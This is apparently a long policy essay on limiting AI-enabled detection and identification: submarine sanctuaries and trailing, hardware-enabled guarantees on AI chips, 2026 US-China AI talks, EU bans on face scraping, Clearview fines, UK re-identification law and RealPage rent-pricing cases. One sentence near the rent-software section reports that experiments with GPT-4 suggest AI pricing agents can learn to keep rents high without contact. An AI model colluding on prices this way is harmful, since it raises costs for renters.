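During the Cold War, arms control specialists proposed several ways to protect missile submarines, but no treaty adopted them. Governments could have agreed to keep anti-submarine forces out of designated sanctuaries, reduce the number of attack submarines, ban the trailing of missile submarines, or restrict large listening arrays.

In 1982 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev suggested that the Soviet Union and the United States withdraw their missile submarines from their wide patrol areas and keep them within agreed limits. The United States had little reason to accept, because Soviet submarines were already moving closer to home, while American ones relied on the open ocean to stay hidden.

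A sanctuary also tells an enemy where to aim. Suppose a nuclear warhead can destroy any submarine within 5 kilometres. Then 1,000 warheads could cover about

1,000 × π × 5² ≈ 79,000 square kilometres

A submarine sanctuary has to be very large to be safe, because an attacker could cover a small one with warheads and destroy the submarines inside. Covering 3 million square kilometres, the size of the bastion in Stefanick's model, would take about 38,000 warheads.

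A large submarine sanctuary is hard to police. To prove that an American attack submarine had entered, the Soviet Union would have had to detect it using the kind of sensor the rules were meant to make less threatening. A complaint would also have shown the Americans how well Soviet sensors worked.

The US Navy had its own reasons to object to sanctuaries. Soviet attack submarines could have sheltered in one between raids on Atlantic convoys, and the ships guarding the bastions could have gone elsewhere. According to Stefanick, the American Maritime Strategy of 1986 instead stated openly that US attack submarines would threaten Soviet missile submarines in their bastions throughout a war. The United States then had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific, nearly twice as many as in 2022.

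### Restraint without a treaty

The United States could decide unilaterally not to hunt Chinese missile submarines. Its public strategy no longer emphasises hunting them, but its officials have sent mixed signals. In 2018 the head of US Pacific Command told Congress that China's armed missile submarines "must be countered", which could mean hunting the submarines or shooting down their missiles. Stefanick quotes David Logan, a specialist in Chinese nuclear strategy, who suggests that limiting the hunt might reduce the risk of nuclear war but weaken American advantages in a conventional war.

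Logan's concern is that the US Navy could threaten the missile submarines while looking for something else. Suppose 16 Chinese attack submarines and four missile submarines are in the same sea. American crews find each with a probability of 50% and try to sink only the attack submarines, but mistake one missile submarine in ten for an attack submarine. Each missile submarine then has a 5% chance of being sunk by mistake, and the chance of losing at least one is

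1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

If AI reduced the mistakes to one in 100, the chance would fall to about 2%. A navy that wants to spare missile submarines therefore benefits from better classification software, and a ban on AI sonar could make it harder to avoid attacking them. This might not reassure China, because a crew has to find a missile submarine before it can identify it.

States could make a narrower promise that covers trailing in peacetime. In March 1993 the American attack submarine USS Grayling collided with a Russian missile submarine it was following in the Barents Sea. President Bill Clinton expressed regret and ordered a review, but the two countries did not agree to end trailing. A ban on trailing with active sonar, the most alarming form, would be the easiest to check because the crew being followed can hear the pulses. It would still allow silent trailing, which is the most common form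 and which the crew may not detect.

American restraint that China can't verify may still be worthwhile. It would free American attack submarines for other work, keep them out of dangerous waters and reduce the chance of an accident, even if Chinese planners assumed the United States wasn't holding back. But a president could quickly reverse it, so China would be unwise to rely on it.

### Guarantees built into AI chips

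Some researchers hope that hardware could make promises about AI easier to verify. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe AI chips that carry an extra processor inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done, or prevent it from breaking agreed rules. One use they consider is supporting strategic stability. For example, a country might promise that its largest AI systems were not learning to track a rival's launchers.

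Two rivals would each suspect the other of hiding a weakness in the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each could supply its own guarantee processor, with the device locking itself if the two disagreed. Inspectors would also watch the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in 1,000, the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices would be

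1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

For a batch of only 100, it would be about 10%. Sampling is therefore better at exposing large-scale cheating. Aarne and Petrie combine it with other safeguards. They accept that small amounts of unregistered computing power would remain outside the system, because they mainly want to govern the most powerful models.

That is a serious weakness here because a program that recognises one type of launcher or submarine can be far smaller than a leading chatbot, and might run on a few ordinary chips. The guarantee would be more effective against a large AI system that planned the whole search or designed new sensors. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the chips could reduce what an inspection reveals, because they could confirm that a rule was followed without displaying the data. States would still have to work out what the rule should prohibit, since training an AI system to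 detect attack submarines by sonar looks almost the same as training one to detect missile submarines.

### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), the United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The official Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), adds that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication.

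The governments left much of this vague. The American fact sheet did not define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

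After the presidents met again in Shenzhen that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Even if both countries kept the promise, it would not limit detection. AI could locate every missile submarine in the Pacific without breaking the rule, as long as a person gave the order to attack.

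Neither Xinhua's list nor Bessent's remarks mention submarines, mobile launchers or the use of AI to find them. The two governments may have raised the subject in private, but they have announced nothing about it.

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and avoid accidents. Neither includes verification or enforcement, so they are not arms control. Washington and Beijing could still use them to raise the subject of detection. Lonergan cites a 2021 Chinese position paper that warned that military AI could damage the strategic balance. But the former American officials in Chow's report valued the talks for what they might reveal about China's progress and vulnerabilities, which gives China a reason to say little.

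### Restraint compared with better hiding

States may prefer to protect their forces by measures that need no one else's consent. Quieter machinery and better decoys threaten no one, and they keep working if a rival breaks an agreement. Extra missiles, by contrast, may frighten the rival into building more. Active protection, such as guarding a bastion, threatens only forces that come close to hunt for submarines. But it ties up much of a navy, so Stefanick expects China and Russia to look to mines, underwater sensors and drones for cheaper protection.

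If Stefanick is right that missile submarines will stay safe for another 20 years or more, a treaty limiting detection would use up political effort on a small danger. It might also do harm, because a ban on seabed arrays or underwater drones would remove sensors that protect a bastion. This argument against broad limits on technology is strong for submarines but weaker for launchers, which satellites can photograph and which may have to hide in a much smaller area.

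The case for acting early rests on what happens after a breakthrough. Suppose two governments are equally likely to be the first to find a way to track the other's whole force. The winner gains 30 and the loser suffers a loss of 100. Before either knows who will win, each expects

½ × 30 − ½ × 100 = −35

Both governments would do better with a ban, which leaves each at zero. But once one has won, it would have to give up its gain of 30 to sign. They are in much the same position as Hirshleifer's farmers, who could insure each other only before the forecast arrived. Even before either has won, with these numbers, a government would refuse a ban if it thought its chance of winning was above 77%, and a country with a clear lead in AI might well think so.

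The negotiators of the ABM Treaty faced a similar problem with defences that nobody had invented yet. They agreed to discuss specific limits if systems based on "other physical principles", such as lasers, appeared. In 1985 the Reagan administration decided that this wording allowed it to develop and test such systems in space, and leading senators disputed that reading for years. A treaty on detection could include a similar duty to consult. But a laser test in space is hard to hide, whereas a government that had secretly learned to find its rival's submarines would have to reveal that it could do so to comply.

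## Laws against identification tools and pricing software

It should be easier to enforce a national law against a face-search company than a treaty against a government's navy, because the state can demand the company's records, fine it or shut it down. But police and security services are often these companies' main customers, and ministers who want the tool themselves may be reluctant to ban it.

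### Europe's bans on face scraping and live identification

The EU's AI Act prohibits a short list of practices, two of which concern facial recognition. The first covers AI systems that build or expand a face database through "untargeted scraping", the automatic copying of as many faces as possible from the internet or CCTV. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the police are not exempt, although they may still collect pictures of a particular suspect. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, points out in *Prohibited practices* that people who post photographs of themselves are not agreeing to be included in a face database.

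The ban has large gaps. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it does not seem to stop police from using databases that companies built before it took effect. It also covers only faces, not voice recordings or forum posts, so it would not have stopped Lermen and colleagues from building their matching system from Reddit archives, though general data protection law might apply.

The second ban stops police from identifying people remotely and in real time in publicly accessible places. The European Parliament had supported a full ban in June 2023, but the compromise that December allowed exceptions, as Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light* recounts. Police may use live identification to:

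- search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- find a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

Each country must first pass a law that permits these uses. A judge or independent authority must then approve each one, though in an emergency the police may start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, two trained people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The police may look only for a particular person, except in some terrorism cases. But finding one suspect in a crowd of 50,000 may still require checking everyone else.

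The AI Act's ban on real-time biometric identification also does not stop police from recording a protest and searching the footage days later. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) stresses that the Act treats searches of recordings separately. These searches usually need approval and some link to a crime. For someone deciding whether to march, being identified days later is little different from being identified on the spot. The Act also exempts systems used only for national security, and it does not bind Britain, where police have already used live facial recognition at a protest.

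The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, but enforcement began only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Future of Privacy Forum puts the start of enforcement a year earlier, but the difference may have mattered little in practice, because in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). That September, Denmark's regulator announced its first completed inspections, which included telemarketing firms (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but no regulator appears to have announced one under either facial recognition ban.

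An amendment in July 2026 prohibited AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The two prohibitions apply from 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Neither concerns identification, but the way the European Commission began to enforce them may be a useful precedent. According to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the Commission immediately asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping such apps off their services. Similar pressure on app stores and search engines could make a foreign face-search tool harder to find, even if its maker ignored European regulators.

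### Clearview and the problem of a company abroad

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from the internet into a face database that police forces pay to search. Italy and France each fined it €20 million in 2022 under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and the Netherlands fined it €30 million in 2024. Italy also ordered it to delete its data on people in Italy. Clearview has no office in the EU and has reportedly not paid these fines. If a regulator has only a one-in-ten chance of collecting a €35 million fine, the expected cost to the company is €3.5 million, which it may accept as a business expense.

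Britain's Information Commissioner fined Clearview more than £7.5 million in May 2022, but a tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner had no power to do so. A higher tribunal partly reversed that decision in October 2025, and Clearview took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it in October 2026. According to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026), the main questions are whether Clearview or its customers monitor the behaviour of people in Britain, and whether work for foreign governments puts a private company beyond British data protection law. The campaign group Privacy International argues that only the governments can claim such an exemption.

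An order to delete data may threaten Clearview more than a fine. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that the company argued such an order could end its business. Complying may be difficult because a photograph seldom shows which country the people in it live in. But a deletion order is effective only if a court can make the company obey it.

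In 2022, Clearview settled a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law by agreeing to stop selling its face database to most private companies in the United States. It could still sell to federal agencies and to police outside Illinois. A later settlement offered people in the database a share of the company's future value instead of immediate cash, which would have given them a financial interest in its success. An appeals court rejected that deal in 2026 because the judges thought the lawyers had not properly represented everyone affected, according to Bilyk (2026) in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say*.

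The American government, meanwhile, is a Clearview customer. The collection *clearview*, made up of posts by Cushing and Masnick on the website Techdirt, describes ICE's spending on the company and a leaked document listing the agency's many other surveillance tools. Regulators have had more success with customers in their own countries. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police about €250,000 for using Clearview. The fine was small, but the authority could enforce it because the police are within its jurisdiction.

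### Britain's offence of re-identification

Under Britain's Data Protection Act 2018, it can be a crime to identify people from records that have had their names removed. For example, if a hospital replaces patients' names with codes before sharing their records, anyone who knowingly or recklessly works out who the patients are without the hospital's consent can be fined.

The Act allows several defences, including preventing crime and acting in the public interest. Journalists and academics have a defence if they intend to publish and reasonably believe that doing so would be in the public interest. Security researchers may test whether the anonymisation works if they mean no harm and reasonably believe the test is in the public interest. They must also notify the Information Commissioner or the organisation responsible for the data, within 72 hours where feasible.

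There appears to be no reported prosecution for this offence. The law may have deterred some people, but re-identification is also hard to discover, since someone can do it on their own computer and tell nobody.

The offence probably does not protect most pseudonymous writers, because it covers personal data that an organisation has processed to remove people's identities. A nurse who posts under a nickname has never given a name, so there may be nothing to "re-identify" in the legal sense. Anonymous conference reviews and Anthropic's redacted interviews with scientists fit the wording better, because an organisation withheld or removed the names. A person in Britain who asks an AI system who wrote a text might therefore commit an offence with some texts and not with others.

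Laws elsewhere have a similar gap. California restricts the re-identification of anonymised patient records, and Japan forbids companies from re-identifying data anonymised through a legally defined process. Both laws protect only people whose data someone else anonymised.

General data protection law applies more broadly in some cases. An employer in Britain or the EU who searches for the author of a critical post is handling personal data and needs a legal justification. A curious neighbour who runs the same search and keeps the result private probably falls under the exemption for purely personal activity. The neighbour is likely to lose that exemption by publishing the name, but by then the writer has already been exposed.

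### Rent software in American courts

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued it, alleging that competing landlords supplied confidential data on rents and occupancy, which the software then used to advise their rivals. RealPage settled with the department in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing or paying a penalty. It agreed that:

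- its software would not use competitors' confidential data when recommending a rent
- it would train its models only on confidential data at least 12 months old
- it would remove or redesign features that discouraged rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices
- a court-appointed monitor would check its compliance

The age limit matters because old data is a poor guide to a rival's current prices. In the earlier cartel model, if firms need 12 months to notice a discount, not even two can sustain collusion at a monthly δ of 0.9, but as many as eight can at 0.99. Landlords can also see each other's advertised rents, so the settlement mainly hides discounts and signed leases that are never advertised.

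Renters brought their own cases. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court approved their settlements in the autumn, though one legal expert called the approval "not the final word necessarily". Five attorneys general can still seek fines and court orders, but not damages for their residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*.

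California and New York both passed laws on pricing software in 2025. California's, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry. It bars companies from using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing anyone into adopting the price such an algorithm recommends. The term means a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law also makes cases easier to bring, because a plaintiff's complaint does not have to include facts that rule out independent decisions by the firms. No court appears to have blocked the law.

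New York's law covers only housing but goes further. It prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that collects data from several landlords, analyses it and recommends prices. Unlike the federal settlement, it makes no exception for public data. RealPage sued, arguing that its recommendations are speech. In 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of part of the law after finding that the company was "marginally" likely to win on that argument (Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*). New York has asked the judge to reconsider, which RealPage opposes (Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*).

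California's law is probably easier to defend because it punishes an agreement or coercion, whereas New York's can punish a landlord for taking advice. But neither California's law nor the federal settlement forbids a landlord's own AI system from reading public advertisements and learning, without any contact with competitors, that rent cuts start price wars. The experiments with GPT-4 suggest that this could keep prices high.

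### Where a law can intervene

These laws restrict collecting the data, building the tool, using it or acting on the result. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken some of these restrictions much more than others.

| Point of control | Who can see a breach? | How cheap is evasion? | What do open-weight models change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Websites, if they notice bulk copying | Cheap for anyone abroad or with an old archive | Little, though a model may already have learned from the data |
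| Building the tool | Regulators, if a company sells it openly | Moderate, because a company that moves abroad may lose customers | Anyone with some skill can assemble a private tool |
| Using it | The provider or an auditor, through search records | Cheap for a private person, harder for a large organisation | No provider keeps a record or can refuse |
| Acting on the result | Usually the person harmed | Often cheap, because an employer can give another reason | Almost nothing |

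Controls on collection work best when the data comes from a few suppliers who can refuse to provide it. RealPage needed landlords to hand over confidential rent data, and each landlord was a possible witness. Clearview could copy public photographs without asking anyone, and a ban on new scraping would not remove the copies it already has.

Banning identification tools works better for faces than for writing. A face-search company needs a huge database and has to advertise to find customers. Lermen's system for identifying people from their writing combined ordinary office tasks that no law could sensibly ban. A law would have to prohibit combining them to identify people, and a regulator can't determine that purpose from the code.

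Rules on use can restrain police forces and large companies, because these organisations have auditors, staff who may report misuse, and budgets that somebody checks. The rules do much less to restrain an individual stalker. But the oversight of organisations disappears if a government exempts its own agencies or forbids outsiders to see the search records.

### What restrictions cost

These tools are useful to police. London's Metropolitan Police credited live facial recognition with more than 900 arrests in the year to September 2025, and counted ten false alerts among about 3 million faces. Many of those arrests would probably not have met the EU's conditions. Some of the people arrested may not be convicted, and officers might have found some of them anyway, but a ban would let some dangerous people stay hidden for longer. Requiring approval and public records for each use would preserve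 more of this benefit than a ban, though it protects protesters only if the approving authority is independent.

Laws meant to stop misuse can also harm researchers. In 2016 academics in Melbourne showed they could recover doctors' identities from a health dataset the Australian government had published. The government withdrew the data and proposed making re-identification a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Critics pointed out that the bill could deter the people who find such mistakes, and it never passed. British law gives testers a better defence than the Australian bill did, but a cautious university might still avoid research whose legality depends on a court finding it in the public interest.

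Limits on pricing software can also reduce competition. A landlord with 20 flats may use such software because it can't afford an analyst, while one with 20,000 can build its own. Software may also recommend a rent cut sooner than a manager would when flats stand empty. The federal settlement preserves some of these benefits by leaving public data available, but it also leaves more room for software that learns to keep rents high.

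### Protecting people after exposure

Another approach is to accept that some secrets will come out and protect the people they expose. Dismissing an employee is easier to detect than secretly searching for a writer's name, and the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive relies on this. If someone reports lawbreaking at work and then loses their job, the employer has to prove that it had another reason. The directive also covers people who reported anonymously and were later identified.

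Such laws would have to work extremely well to replace anonymity. A writer's chance of punishment is the chance that someone identifies them, multiplied by the chance of punishment after that. Suppose these are 1% and 60%:

0.01 × 0.6 = 0.6%

If AI raises the chance of identification to 50%, the risk of being identified and punished becomes 30%. To bring that risk back to 0.6%, the law would have to cut the chance of punishment after identification from 60% to 1.2%. Few employment laws are likely to achieve that, since cases take years and a careful employer can wait a few months before finding fault with someone's work.

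The directive also does not cover an employee who merely has unpopular politics. A law against retaliation offers little when the government is the one retaliating, and a person hiding from a violent former partner needs their address to stay secret. Such a law is more useful to a well-known author whose style a model can recognise even after a rewrite, because that author can no longer rely on secrecy. European legislators included both protections in the directive, which punishes retaliation and requires organisations to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential.
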